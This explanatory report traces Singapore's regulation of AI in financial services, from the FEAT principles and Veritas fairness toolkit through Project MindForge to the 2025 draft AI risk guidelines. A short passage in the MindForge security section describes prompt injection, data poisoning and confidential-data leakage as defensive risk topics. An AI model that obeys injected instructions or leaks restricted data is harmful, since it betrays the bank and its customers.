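# From the Veritas Initiative to Project MindForge and the MAS Guidelines on AI Risk Management

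## The FEAT principles and the Veritas Initiative, 2018–2023

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and, according to the law firm CMS's guide *Financial services in Singapore*, its only regulator of financial services. It regulates banks, insurers, capital markets firms and payment providers, which it calls financial institutions. Since 2018 it has developed in stages its expectations for how these firms use artificial intelligence. It started with fourteen short, voluntary principles, and by October 2026 it had issued Guidelines on AI Risk Management for every financial institution, as reported in Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

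### What MAS can require

MAS sorts the legal and regulatory texts it administers into eight kinds, from Acts of Parliament to policy statements, in a list reproduced by the compliance website AML-CFT. For AI, the relevant distinction is between notices and guidelines. A notice places legal duties on a class of firms, and MAS can make it a crime to breach one. Notice 603, for instance, covers bank branches and cash machines. Guidelines describe principles or best practice. A firm that departs from them commits no offence and faces no civil penalty, but MAS may count the lapse when it assesses the firm's overall risk. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* describes the existing guidelines on outsourcing and technology risk in the same way.

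Banks have long relied on statistical models to score borrowers and spot fraud. Model risk management is how a firm finds, tests for and limits the harm its models can do when they are wrong or misused.

Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content, usually from a large general-purpose model trained on vast amounts of data. An AI agent plans and carries out several steps, often using other software, with limited human direction. CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) reports that agents in finance often review documents and draft structured assessments. Lim (2026), in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*, reports that they increasingly work autonomously. Most of these developments came after the events below. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, three years after the Veritas Initiative began.

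### The FEAT principles

On 12 November 2018 MAS published its principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) for the use of AI and data analytics in finance. MAS (2018) wrote them with a committee of senior industry figures, co-chaired by MAS's chief data officer, David Hardoon, and Hsieh Fu Hua, co-founder of PrimePartners. MAS called the document guidance and filed it on its website among monographs and information papers. The stated aim, according to the OECD's entry on the *Principles to Promote Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency*, was to give firms foundational principles "to consider".

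The annex to FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from an international financial inclusion programme, reprints all fourteen FEAT principles. Four concern fairness, and one of these is that a firm should be able to justify using any personal attribute, such as sex or marital status, in an automated decision. An ethics principle is that a firm should hold such decisions to at least the standard it applies to human decisions. Five principles concern accountability, including that customers should have a channel to ask about a decision, appeal against it and request a review, and that a firm is accountable for models it buys as well as those it builds. A transparency principle is that customers who ask should get a clear explanation of which data the firm used about them and how that data affected the outcome.

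These principles are hard to apply. The first fairness principle says that AI-driven decisions should not "systematically" disadvantage individuals or groups unless the firm can justify it, but it is unclear when a disadvantage is systematic or what counts as a justification. Researchers had by then devised dozens of mathematical measures of fairness, many of which conflict. In *Assessing AI fairness in finance*, McCalman (2021) points out that the principles gave no help in choosing among them. McCalman works at Gradient Institute, a non-profit research group that helped build the remedy.

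### Veritas: phase one

That remedy was the Veritas Initiative, which MAS announced on 13 November 2019 as a way for firms to check their systems against FEAT. MAS (2019) said the founding consortium had 17 members: MAS, the professional services firm EY, the innovation company SGInnovate and 14 financial institutions, including DBS, HSBC, AXA and Ping An. They planned to start with customer marketing, risk scoring and fraud detection, and to report in the second half of 2020.

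Phase one was narrower than that, and a little late. It covered only fairness, in two banking uses, according to *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas* (2021), a set of slides by the MAS official Li Xuchun. The uses were credit risk scoring, in which a model estimates how likely a borrower is to repay, and customer marketing, in which a model picks the people who will get an offer. Finextra reported that the Singaporean bank UOB and the AI company Element AI worked on credit risk scoring, while HSBC, IAG Firemark Labs and Gradient Institute worked on customer marketing. MAS declared the phase complete on 6 January 2021, in *Veritas Initiative Addresses Implementation Challenges In The Responsible Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). By then the consortium had 25 members, and it published two white papers along with open-source code for both uses.

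The method has five parts, which Li labels A to E. Before starting, a firm decides the scope and depth of the assessment.

In Part A, the people responsible for the system describe its purpose and context. They write down who might be disadvantaged, what harms and benefits the system can bring those people, and what fairness means in this case. In Part B they check the data and the model for unintended bias. In Part C they measure the disadvantage, using measures they have chosen and justified. Part D requires a reason for every personal attribute the system uses. In Part E they examine whether the firm's monitoring would detect the system drifting away from its fairness goals after launch. The firm then writes a self-assessment, takes in comments from colleagues and reports externally.

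The first version had 18 questions. The system's designers and operators answered them, and an independent assessor judged how well the system matched the FEAT fairness principles. The system's owners, rather than the assessor, decided what fairness meant. McCalman describes this as asking the owners to "stake a claim" by stating their objective, preferably at the design stage, and then producing evidence that the system meets it. He gives the example of hiring, where one employer sets gender quotas and another hides applicants' gender from the recruiters, and both can call their process fair even though they will hire different people.

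An obvious weakness is that a firm choosing its own standard can choose one that makes it look good. McCalman answers that firms can share parts of an assessment with customers, regulators or outside ethics panels, who can then dispute the standard. This depends on firms actually sharing them, and in 2021 he said only that he hoped they would.

The marketing team tried the method on an invented system for selling personal loans. They reasoned that if marketing leads someone to take out a loan they would not otherwise have had, the marketing system is partly responsible for how the loan turns out. So they measured how much the system raised the default rate compared with walk-in customers, both overall and for groups at particular risk. They used synthetic data because a full assessment exposes a bank's aims, performance and customer profiles. Banks on the team also ran internal assessments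 of similar real systems.

The designers expected banks to fit all this into their existing model risk management, which dealt mainly with financial harm. A large bank may run hundreds of models, and fully assessing each one would be unworkable. McCalman suggests sorting them by factors such as complexity, autonomy and the number of people affected, with a full assessment for the riskiest and perhaps none for a model that only informs research.

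### Veritas: phase two and the toolkit

In February 2022 the consortium, which by then had 27 industry members, published five white papers that extended the method to the rest of FEAT. According to MAS (2022), Swiss Re and Accenture refined the fairness method and applied it to insurance underwriting, the decision whether to cover someone and on what terms. UOB, AXA and Accenture wrote the part on ethics and accountability and tested it on customer marketing and insurance fraud. Standard Chartered, HSBC and the software company Truera worked on transparency, using credit scoring and marketing as their cases.

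The papers came with a checklist that covers a system's life, from design and data preparation to building, launch and monitoring. It begins with questions for the firm as a whole, such as whether it has a standard process for identifying groups at risk. Twelve fairness questions then apply to each system. They keep the logic of the five parts and add detail. For example, a firm should document what trade-offs it could achieve between its fairness and commercial goals, and why it chose the one it did. It should also account for proxies, meaning data that stands in for a personal attribute, as a postcode may for ethnicity.

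Accenture and Bank of China built the first version of the software, which automated the fairness measurements. A consortium of 31 members released version 2.0 on 26 June 2023. MAS (2023) said the new version also covered ethics, accountability and transparency, but the package's documentation, PyPI's *Veritas Toolkit*, describes computations for fairness and transparency only. Some questions, such as whether a board has defined the company's values, have to be answered by people because a program can't calculate the answer.

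To use the toolkit, an analyst loads a model's predictions and the true outcomes, and specifies which groups to compare. The credit-scoring example in the documentation compares applicants by sex and by marital status, with accuracy as the performance measure and a user-set fairness threshold of 80. The software calculates performance and fairness measures and shows the trade-offs between them. It also estimates how much each protected attribute matters to the model and which variables contribute most to a bias. It offers ways to reduce that bias, such as reweighting the data or moving the cut-off for approval. It also helps explain the model's predictions, both overall and for a single applicant. A later release, also on PyPI, can export its results to AI Verify, a Singaporean platform for testing AI.

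Seven firms had meanwhile piloted the method within their own governance: BNY Mellon, DBS, HSBC, OCBC, Singlife, Standard Chartered and UOB. MAS reported that the pilots had shown the need for one consistent framework across countries, controls in proportion to risk, and staff training. Its announcement did not give the number of models the pilots had changed. Google also took part, applying the method to the detection of fraudulent payments on Google Pay in India.

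### An illustration: two groups of loan applicants

The following numbers are invented, to illustrate the method. A bank tests a credit model on 1,500 applicants from two groups. Assume that it knows who would have repaid. (A real lender has to estimate this, since people it turns down never get the chance.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Approved | 720 (72%) | 300 (60%) |
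| Would repay | 800 | 350 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 680 (85%) | 280 (80%) |

Group B's approval rate is 12 percentage points lower than group A's. It is 83% of group A's rate, so the model passes if the bank's minimum is 80% and fails if it is 90%. But among people who would repay, the gap is only 5 points. Someone who defines fairness as equal access to credit will look at the 12-point gap, while someone who defines it as equal treatment of equally reliable borrowers will look at the 5-point gap.

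To close the first gap, the bank would have to approve 60 more applicants from group B. Of the 200 group B applicants it refused, 70 would repay and 130 would not, so if it picked at random, about 39 of the 60 new borrowers would default. The bank could reduce that number by approving the applicants with the highest scores first, but some of them would still end up with debts they could not pay, which is also a harm.

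Veritas supplies the table and requires the bank to write down its reasoning. The bank decides which gap counts, how large a gap is tolerable and whether any remaining gap is justified.

### What Veritas left open

McCalman calls the assessments voluntary and hopes they will become common practice. A bank could skip them, or run them only on models it expected to pass, without breaching FEAT or Veritas. The pilots show that some large firms were willing to try the assessments, but they provide little evidence about the firms that did not take part.

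The second gap was technical. Veritas focused on predictive models, whose output is a score, a category or a yes or no. In the example above, an analyst can therefore count approvals, split them by group and compare them with what borrowers later did. Generative AI's outputs can't be counted this way, so the toolkit could not assess its fairness. *Emerging Risks and Opportunities of Generative AI for Banks*, a paper by the MindForge Consortium, the successor group to Veritas, acknowledged this limitation and introduced a new risk framework for the technology.

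When two customers ask a bank's chatbot why the bank declined their loans, it might give one a list of steps that would improve her chances and the other a polite paragraph with no useful information. Both replies may be accurate, and there is no correct answer to check either against. To measure a disadvantage, testers must first decide what a good reply contains and then score a large number of replies. They can, for instance, count how often replies mention the right to appeal, but any such count captures only part of what makes one answer more helpful than another.

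The same question can also produce different text on a second try, and the MindForge Consortium warns that even a change in the prompt's punctuation can alter the result. A tester who sees two customers receive different answers therefore has to repeat the question many times to learn whether the difference is related to who the customers are. Part B of the method is also difficult to apply. A bank that trains a credit model on its own lending records can search them for bias, but if it buys a language model from a technology company, it may never see the text the model was trained on.

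## Project MindForge's risk framework for generative AI, 2023–2024

MAS announced Project MindForge, its project on generative AI, on 26 June 2023, the day it released version 2.0 of the Veritas toolkit. Heng Swee Keat, then Singapore's deputy prime minister, presented both in a speech in Zurich, *DPM Heng Swee Keat at the Point Zero Forum 2023* (Heng, 2023). The project would combine the banks' data and expertise with the technology of "top AI companies".

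Six banks joined Project MindForge: DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citi, HSBC and Standard Chartered. They worked with MAS, the Association of Banks in Singapore, the technology firms Google and Microsoft, and the consultancy Accenture. On 15 November 2023, MAS announced that phase one was complete and released an executive summary. MAS said it would publish the full whitepaper in January 2024, according to *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop Generative AI Risk Framework* (2023), Mondo Visione's reprint of the announcement. Visitors to that year's Singapore FinTech Festival could try the project's experiments at a booth, according to the festival's *MindForge official launch*. The whitepaper came out in May 2024, according to Fintech News Singapore and the law firm Linklaters.

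MAS officials sponsored and directed the project, and MAS's chief fintech officer wrote the whitepaper's foreword. The MindForge Consortium still presents the whitepaper as "a private sector perspective", and the document places no duties on banks. According to a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS publishes information paper on cyber risks associated with generative AI*, MAS later told firms they could refer to this "industry-led" document.

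### Seven areas of risk

The consortium sorted the risks into seven areas. Four follow the FEAT headings of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, and the other three cover law, stability and security. The consortium suggested controls for each area, mostly as things a bank "may" do.

The new difficulty for fairness and bias is that banks can't inspect the training data. Much of it is internet text, which may favour one culture, sex, period or political view. Developers also build models on top of other models, and pass the bias on. The consortium suggests that banks ask suppliers for a report on the training data. If a supplier refuses, the bank can write warranties about bias and accuracy into the contract. The first FEAT principle covers unjustified disadvantage from a system's decisions. The consortium wants to extend it to the system's whole life cycle, since the disadvantage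 may start in the design.

Ethics and impact covers harms that a credit-scoring model can't cause, such as a chatbot insulting a customer or manipulating her into a purchase she doesn't understand. Training large models also uses a lot of energy. Banks can test outputs against their codes of conduct, and use independent evaluators when the stakes justify it. To save energy, they can reuse existing models and store the answers to repeated requests.

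FEAT already made firms accountable for the models they buy. With generative AI, however, the supplier chooses the training data and the filters, and a bank may have no power to change either. If the system gives a harmful answer, the bank may not know whether the model or the prompt caused it. The consortium recommends agreeing each side's responsibilities in writing, inspecting suppliers periodically and having people review outputs. It concedes that if staff must check nearly every output, the checking may use up the time the system was supposed to save.

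Under transparency and explainability, the consortium gives the example of an investment assistant that recommends crypto assets. The bank should know whether the customer asked for them or the system based the recommendation on crypto posts she "liked" on social media. Customers may also mistake a chatbot for a person, so the consortium suggests telling them they are dealing with a machine, offering them a human and not giving chatbots human names or faces. Developers should also reword prompts slightly and see how much the answers change. The consortium considers it too early to require minimum accuracy standards for explanations of generative AI's output.

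The legal and regulatory area covers copyright, privacy, which country data is processed in and whether the bank can delete it. For example, a marketing team that generates pictures of students and athletes could infringe the copyright in photographs used to train the model. Banks can have their lawyers review such uses and can require suppliers to comply with the law. But the consortium argues that standards for copyright and privacy need guidance across all sectors, because the problem is not specific to finance.

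Monitoring and stability is only partly new, since firms are already expected under FEAT to review their models for accuracy, and older models also went out of date as conditions changed. Generative models can also hallucinate, producing false statements that sound authoritative. The consortium suggests keeping a library of known prompts and running them regularly and whenever the bank changes the model or its instructions. Alerts can then warn staff when the answers get worse.

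Finally, cyber and data security includes attacks that need only ordinary language, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker words a request so that the system ignores its restrictions. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the material from which a model learns. A model can also leak confidential data in reply to an innocent question. The consortium therefore advises banks not to train a model on anything its intended users are not allowed to see. A bank can also use the application around the model to restrict its access to data. The whitepaper largely excludes criminals' use of generative AI. Rahmat Lim & Partners note that MAS's paper on cyber risks covers that subject, including deepfakes and phishing.

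The consortium judged the fourteen FEAT principles broadly sufficient for generative AI but recommended adding all three new areas. It also found FEAT's scope too narrow. FEAT covers technology that "assists or replaces human decision-making", and a program that drafts an email may do neither.

### The reference architecture

The whitepaper also contains a reference architecture, a general plan of the parts a bank needs to run generative AI. It is "platform-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't depend on any one supplier's products, and the consortium offers it as a sample that banks can adapt. At its centre is a foundation model, the large general-purpose model that produces the text. The consortium divides the controls by layer:

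| Layer | What it does | Safeguard | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Take the question and show the answer | Protect confidential data in questions; assess the answers | Bank |
| Orchestration and integration | Connect the application, the model and the bank's other systems | Restrict access to data and systems | Bank |
| Contextualisation | Adapts the model using the bank's data, instructions or feedback | Make outputs sounder, fairer and easier to explain | Bank |
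| Foundation model | Generates the answer | Assess bias and data protection | Bank and supplier |
| Training data | Gives the model its general knowledge | Look for bias, privacy and copyright problems | Bank and supplier |

All of this runs on computers in a public cloud, a private cloud or the bank's own buildings. Four functions run alongside every layer: security controls, human review, monitoring and measurement of whether the system is worth its cost.

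The consortium's test system shows how a question passes through these layers. A bank employee asks how MAS's anti-money-laundering rules on customer due diligence, the checks a bank makes on its customers, have changed over the years. The developers have already split the policy documents into short passages and stored them in a database that can be searched by meaning. A bank using confidential files would check and label them before storing them.

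The application receives the question and screens it for toxic or manipulative content. The orchestration layer passes it to a retrieval model, which searches the database for the closest passages. If the database held private files, the orchestration layer would also have to block any that the employee had no right to see. The foundation model then receives the question and the passages and writes an answer. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model relevant text without retraining it.

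A second screen checks the answer before the employee sees it. The answer cites its source documents so that she can check it against them. Her feedback and the logs of questions and answers help the developers find faults.

Each safeguard misses some errors that the next one has to catch. A toxicity filter will let through a polite answer that misstates the law, and a citation helps only if the employee reads the source. Retrieval can also miss relevant passages. A question about changes over several years needs every version of a rule, but the search may return only the passages closest to the question's wording. The answer would then be accurate about the versions it covers but omit the others.

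### The Compliance Co-Pilot

UOB, Standard Chartered, HSBC, Citi, Accenture and Microsoft built this test system, which they called the Compliance Co-Pilot, to help compliance officers summarise, compare and explain regulations. They loaded it with anti-money-laundering policies from Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and the United States, and credit risk policies from Singapore and Malaysia. It used one of OpenAI's GPT models as its foundation model and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for toxicity checks.

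Compliance experts from several banks tested the system over several rounds, using a special interface to record errors, bias and toxic content. They rated 76% of its answers to nearly 200 questions within its subject matter as either "accurate" or "accurate but incomplete". The consortium gives no separate figures for the two ratings, so the 76% includes incomplete answers that may leave out a legal duty.

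The testers also compared the system with ChatGPT running GPT-4, but the consortium published no score for ChatGPT. The consortium says retrieval proved effective against hallucination, which is plausible, but readers can't tell from its figures how much retrieval helped.

The developers then rated 18 risks by severity and likelihood. Before safeguards, they rated 15 as high and three as low. With safeguards, 13 of the high risks fell to moderate. The two that stayed high were the lack of accountability from outside suppliers and the unclear origin of the training data. These ratings are the developers' own judgements. The low rating for security reflects the pilot's use of public documents, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether a similar system would leak customer data.

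The Veritas method did not help much either. The team left all twelve of the method's fairness questions unanswered, citing a lack of research on assessing the fairness of generative AI. It judged that FEAT and Veritas covered only five of the 18 risks, and that the other 13, including all four transparency risks, needed more research and broader principles. Elsewhere, the whitepaper concludes that FEAT needs no new transparency principles. These findings are consistent only if the principles set the right goals but banks still lack ways to check whether they have met them.

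In November 2023 MAS also mentioned a possible system for finding hidden links between financial risks, but the whitepaper contains no test of one. The whitepaper rates an assistant for customer service staff and a tool for writing code as medium risk. These assessments were done on paper, with no measured results.

### The suppliers' part in the framework

Google and Microsoft sell the kind of technology that the whitepaper assesses, and Accenture advises companies on adopting it. All three had knowledge that the banks needed. A bank can test a model's answers, but the model's developer knows how it chose the training data and what it filtered out. A cloud provider knows how it stores and protects a customer's prompts. Microsoft's engineers could also help the banks build a working system, and building it revealed problems that the banks would have missed if they had only written a list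 of principles.

They also had a commercial interest in banks adopting generative AI, and in rules that banks could comply with while buying it. MAS had its own ties to one of them, Google Cloud. On 31 May 2023, less than four weeks before Heng's speech, the company announced an agreement with MAS to develop generative AI (Google Cloud, 2023). Heng also said in the speech that Google Cloud would support a new MAS platform of AI resources for the financial sector. In October 2023, UOB became the first bank in Singapore to pilot Microsoft's Copilot assistant, according to Fintech News Singapore.

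Some passages read like marketing. A forecast that generative AI could raise bank employees' productivity by 30% by 2028 comes from Accenture's own research. The advice on running models in-house includes hiring "an experienced consultant". The environmental section suggests that moving to a large cloud provider's data centre may reduce a bank's footprint. These points may be true, but they need evidence from sources with no commercial interest in them.

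The risk framework is more critical of suppliers than their membership of the consortium might suggest. The consortium repeatedly describes their models as opaque, and both of the risks that stayed high in the pilot concern them. The banks had reason to raise these problems, since they remain accountable for whatever they deploy. They also supplied 46 of the people named in the acknowledgements, against 23 from the three companies. No consumer group belonged to the consortium, so no member represented the customers who might be harmed.

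The suppliers' interest matters most in the remedies. The consortium proposed that FEAT define a role for AI providers, but it would enforce that role mainly through their contracts with banks. It also admitted that a bank may be unable to dictate terms to a large developer. A major bank might get a report on the training data by insisting on it, but a small payments firm using the same model probably would not, and the whitepaper offers it little beyond accepting the risk or not buying.

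The whitepaper left detailed controls for later work. In January 2024, the Association of Banks in Singapore took on some of this work with ten banks and Accenture. The working group identified 14 common risks, covered ten, and recommended that other committees deal with the remaining four, in areas such as cybersecurity, data loss and outside suppliers. The resulting *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) draws on more than thirty uses of the technology and sets out nine kinds of safeguard, including staff training and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

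## The 2024 review of banks and the draft Guidelines of November 2025

In mid-2024, soon after the MindForge whitepaper came out, MAS examined how banks were managing the risks of all their AI, including the older predictive models. It published its findings in an information paper, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), which came out on 5 December 2024, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* (2024).

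MAS said it had reviewed "selected banks", but it didn't name them, say how many there were, or explain how it had chosen them, so it is unclear how many banks "most banks" refers to. It set out to collect good practices that other firms could copy, and it criticised very little. Readers mostly have to infer the weaknesses from the practices that only "some" or "a few" banks had adopted.

The paper describes what banks were doing and sets no new requirements. MAS wrote that other financial institutions "should take reference from" the good practices when they develop and use AI. Its existing notices and guidelines on technology, data and outsourcing continued to apply.

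### What MAS found in the banks

The banks used AI to flag suspicious transactions, estimate how many borrowers would repay early, recommend products and forecast cash withdrawals. They often used decision-tree models, which sort cases through a series of branching questions. Analysts can work out which facts most affect such a model's predictions.

Separate departments usually handle an AI system's security, privacy and accuracy, so a problem can end up with no department responsible for it. Several banks had therefore set up forums where these departments met with auditors and business units to agree on standards and examine difficult cases. Most banks had also adopted principles covering the same topics as FEAT, but only some had matched those principles to specific controls and named the teams responsible for them.

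A bank also has to know where it uses AI, which is hard because a long-established statistical method such as logistic regression can count as AI or as ordinary statistics. To define AI, most banks adapted the definition of a model in their existing rules, and some looked in particular for uncertainty in a system's outputs. The model risk team often made the final decision.

Most banks then recorded what they found in an AI inventory. A typical entry gives the system's purpose, owner, risk rating and approvals, the other systems it depends on, and whether it uses personal data. It also gives the scope of the approval, which MAS stressed because a model that works in one country may rely on data and assumptions that don't apply in another. A few banks still kept their inventories in spreadsheets, which MAS criticised because spreadsheets go out of date easily and can't track approvals automatically.

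Most banks made developers justify using a complex model over a simpler one. Some also had them build the simpler model to show how much the complex one improved on it. Testers looked at how models performed for different groups of customers and with unusual inputs. They also had to choose a measure of success that suited the model's purpose. For example, a bank that wants its fraud model to miss as few frauds as possible may have to accept more false alarms.

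All the banks had added explainability to their development standards, but they differed on how much they required. Some set a minimum for each type of use. The strictest minimum could apply to credit decisions, where developers had to justify every input and staff had to be able to see easily which inputs drove a particular decision. Other banks let a system's users and owners decide what level was acceptable and give their reasons, which has the same weakness as the Veritas self-assessment.

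Most banks formally assessed fairness where AI could significantly affect individuals, using steps much like those of Veritas. MAS cited the Veritas toolkit's measures as an example of how to measure disadvantage but didn't report how many banks used them.

One bank had an independent unit check all of its AI before launch. Most of the others reserved this for higher-risk systems and gave the rest a peer review, usually by colleagues who were not independent, such as another team of developers in the same unit. If a bank initially rates the risk of a dangerous system too low, the independent unit may therefore never examine it.

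After launch, all the banks monitored their systems for drift, meaning changes in the data or in customers' behaviour that make a model less accurate. Some set early-warning thresholds as well as thresholds for retraining or rebuilding the model. Banks generally had fallback plans for critical functions, and a few had kill switches for systems such as those used in trading. Some let certain models, such as fraud detectors, update themselves, because scammers keep changing their methods. These banks limited the updates, for instance by letting a model retrain on newer data but not alter its own design.

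### Generative AI and AI from suppliers

Banks were still at an early stage of using generative AI. Most used it to help staff with tasks such as coding and summarising, and avoided using it to serve customers unless a person was involved. Banks typically limited how long pilots ran and how many people used them. Most also filtered the models' inputs and outputs, for example by replacing customers' personal details with placeholders.

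Like the MindForge team, MAS found no established methods for explaining generative AI's outputs or assessing their fairness. Testing for accuracy was difficult too.

The more advanced banks dealt with this by checking a model's results on public tests, then trying it on the bank's own tasks, and finally testing the whole system around it. MAS gives the example of summarising customer complaints. A model that summarises well in general may still do badly at this, because it probably wasn't trained on the bank's complaints and lacks information about its services. The bank then has to build a test from its own records, or pay experts to write good summaries for comparison. Banks were also exploring retrieval, the technique behind the Compliance Co-Pilot, but MAS warned that a model can still hallucinate when given the right documents.

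Most of these models came from outside suppliers. Banks generally asked suppliers to tell them about new versions, but a supplier might not report a change it considered immaterial, even if that change affected the bank's results. A supplier can also add AI to software that a bank already uses. Banks were exploring contracts that would require suppliers to give notice or get consent before adding AI, along with extra testing, backup systems and surveys of suppliers. None of these measures removes the risk that many firms will depend on the same model and that one fault could affect them all at once.

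### From good practice to expectations

MAS ended the 2024 information paper by saying it was considering supervisory guidance for all financial institutions in the following year. On 13 November 2025 it published draft Guidelines on AI Risk Management for consultation. They would apply to every financial institution and set out MAS's "supervisory expectations", according to the announcement reprinted by Mondo Visione as *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). Mondaq reports that MAS was concerned that generative AI and AI agents worsened familiar problems such as bias and introduced new ones such as prompt injection.

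The draft counts models, systems and use cases as AI, according to *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. A model turns inputs into an estimate, decision or recommendation. A system combines one or more models with other components, and a use case is the real situation in which a firm applies them. Use cases matter because a bank may use the same language model to draft staff newsletters and to answer customers' questions about their debts. The definition excludes calculators and other tools that only follow fixed rules.

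### Board and senior management oversight

The first of the draft's four parts makes the board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk. They should promote a suitable attitude to risk among staff, make sure existing risk frameworks cover AI, and establish consistent standards and clear accountability across the firm.

MAS also proposed that a firm whose overall AI risk is material should have a dedicated committee drawn from several departments, according to the consultation questions reproduced by the trade association ASIFMA (2026). The proposal builds on the forums that MAS had seen in 2024, which some banks had set up voluntarily. Under the draft, any firm with material AI risk would need a committee, including insurers and payments companies.

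### Systems, policies and procedures

The second part covers finding where a firm uses AI, recording those uses and rating their risk. A firm should use clear definitions and assign responsibility for finding AI in every relevant part of the business. In 2024 MAS saw model risk teams do this work in banks, but many smaller firms have no such team and would have to assign it to someone else.

The firm should then keep an accurate and up-to-date AI inventory and regularly review what it records, so that the entries still make sense as technology changes. For instance, an inventory designed for credit models might have a field for the type of score produced but none for the software that an AI agent can operate. These expectations follow closely from the inventories of 2024.

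Finally, the firm should assess the risk materiality of each use, meaning how much risk it carries. Under the draft, the firm would give each use two ratings, one before controls (inherent risk) and one after them (residual risk). The 2024 information paper describes how banks rated materiality but doesn't draw this distinction. The distinction is useful because a single low rating can't show whether a system is harmless or is dangerous but well controlled.

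### Life cycle controls

Life cycle controls are the safeguards that apply to an AI system from its design to its retirement. Baker McKenzie lists twelve areas of these controls in the draft, and nearly all have a precedent in the 2024 review.

The draft Guidelines expect a firm to use good-quality data that represent the people or situations the system will deal with. The firm should choose algorithms and inputs to suit the system's purpose and risks. It should also decide what a fair outcome is, how much explanation the use requires and where people should oversee the system. Developers should then test the system and document their work well enough for someone else to reproduce it. These expectations follow the banks' standards for data, model selection, fairness, explainability and documentation. In 2024 MAS had discussed human oversight mainly as a safeguard for generative AI, but the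 draft makes it a control for AI in general.

The draft calls for an independent review and a check of technology and cybersecurity before launch. Most banks had only peer-reviewed their lower-risk systems, so this could have meant much more work. But firms may adjust the controls to the risk, so lower-risk systems could receive lighter reviews.

After launch, firms should monitor all their AI, including any they buy, and control changes to it. High-risk uses need a contingency plan, which the banks generally had already. The draft also asks firms to periodically review the combined risk of all their AI. Such a review could reveal, for example, that ten systems with low risk ratings all depend on the same supplier. In 2024, only a few banks had used their inventories for this purpose.

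The draft gives more attention to retiring AI systems than the 2024 review did, which mentioned decommissioning mainly as one way to resolve a fault. In the draft, MAS expects firms to have controls for retiring any system that they no longer need or that has become too risky.

Under the draft Guidelines, controls on suppliers' AI should match the risk of the use it supports. The banks had been trying out contract terms and extra tests for this purpose, and the draft makes such measures a general expectation.

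### Capability and capacity

Under the fourth part of the draft, which covers people and technology, firms should ensure that AI developers are competent and behave properly, and regularly review whether they have enough skilled staff to manage the risks. In its 2024 review, MAS found that banks were training employees and executives, and hiring or training validators with technical knowledge of AI. Under the draft, firms should also have adequate technology infrastructure. The 2024 review has no separate finding on infrastructure, but it describes the private clouds and automated deployment tools that some banks used.

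### Rating the risk of two systems

The draft requires firms to consider at least three dimensions of risk materiality: impact, complexity and reliance. These match the categories most banks were using in 2024. Impact is the harm that customers, the firm or others could suffer if the AI fails or someone misuses it. Complexity depends on the technology, the data and how new the use is. Reliance is greater when the AI has more autonomy and people are less involved in the outcome. Each firm designs its own method for combining the dimensions.

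The following example is invented, and its judgements are not MAS's. A bank uses one system to approve or refuse personal loans and another to summarise internal meetings.

| | Credit-approval model | Meeting summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | High: applicants may lose access to credit or take on debts they can't repay, and the bank may lose money | Low: staff may misremember a decision or miss a task |
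| Complexity | Moderate: a decision-tree model using well-organised data for a familiar purpose | High: a supplier's large language model working from free conversation |
| Reliance | High: the model decides most applications without a person | Low: people who attended the meeting read the summary and can correct it |

The summariser is more complex, but the bank rates the credit model as riskier because its mistakes do more harm and fewer people can catch them.

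The credit model therefore needs strong controls. The bank tests whether it disadvantages particular groups, justifies its inputs and makes sure that staff can explain a refusal to the applicant. An independent unit reviews the model before launch. Afterwards the bank watches for drift, and if the model fails, loan officers take over under a plan they have already practised. For the summariser, the bank might approve one product, check how the supplier stores recordings, ban the tool from confidential meetings and tell staff to correct the summaries, without having to do a fairness study of every meeting.

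These ratings can change even if the software doesn't. Suppose the bank starts using the summariser for the official minutes of its credit committee. Mistakes could now affect loans, and an auditor who reads the minutes a year later can't compare them with what people remember. Impact and reliance have both risen, so the bank should rate the system again and add controls, such as having a committee member sign off each set of minutes.

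The two-step rating can lead a bank to count the same safeguard twice. If a loan officer reviews every refusal, the bank might count this once as lower reliance, which reduces the inherent risk, and again as a control, which reduces the residual risk. The model would then look safer than it is, especially if the officer agrees with nearly everything it recommends. A careful bank would count her review once and check how often she overrules the model.

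### Proportionality

The draft applies to firms ranging from global banks to small payments companies, so MAS proposed that each firm's measures should suit its size, its activities and the risks of its AI. Every firm would need at least basic policies on AI use. A firm that uses AI as an integrated part of its business would also need an AI oversight framework, a way to identify AI, risk materiality assessments and an AI inventory. The life cycle controls and capabilities it needed would depend on their relevance and the risk of each use.

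The boundary between the two groups therefore matters. An annex to the draft gives examples, and according to ASIFMA it treats summarising research papers as a use that isn't integrated. A small fund manager whose analysts occasionally use AI this way might need little more than rules on which tools they may use and what data they may enter. If the firm's investment process came to depend on those summaries, it would have a much weaker case for relying on those rules alone.

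In the consultation paper, MAS also contemplates letting foreign firms' Singapore branches and subsidiaries use their parent's AI risk framework. A global bank would then not have to build a separate one for its Singapore office. But MAS had warned in 2024 against assuming that AI approved in one country is suitable for another. A credit model developed in London may have been trained on data from borrowers whose incomes and debts are quite different from those in Singapore, and a good framework at head office won't correct that unless someone tests the model on local customers.

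### FEAT, the EU AI Act and the proposed timetable

MAS intended the Guidelines to complement the FEAT principles. Fairness and transparency have their own areas among the life cycle controls, and accountability is covered throughout the part on oversight. Baker McKenzie's list has no separate area for ethics. The draft also keeps the central feature of Veritas, which is that each firm decides what "fair" means for its own system. Veritas was voluntary, but a supervisor could now ask any firm for its definition and for evidence that the system meets it.

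The EU AI Act is a binding law that sorts AI systems into risk tiers and bans some uses, while the draft has firms rate the risk of their own AI uses. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* calls the draft generally less prescriptive than the Act, but predicts that its detailed controls would still require major compliance work.

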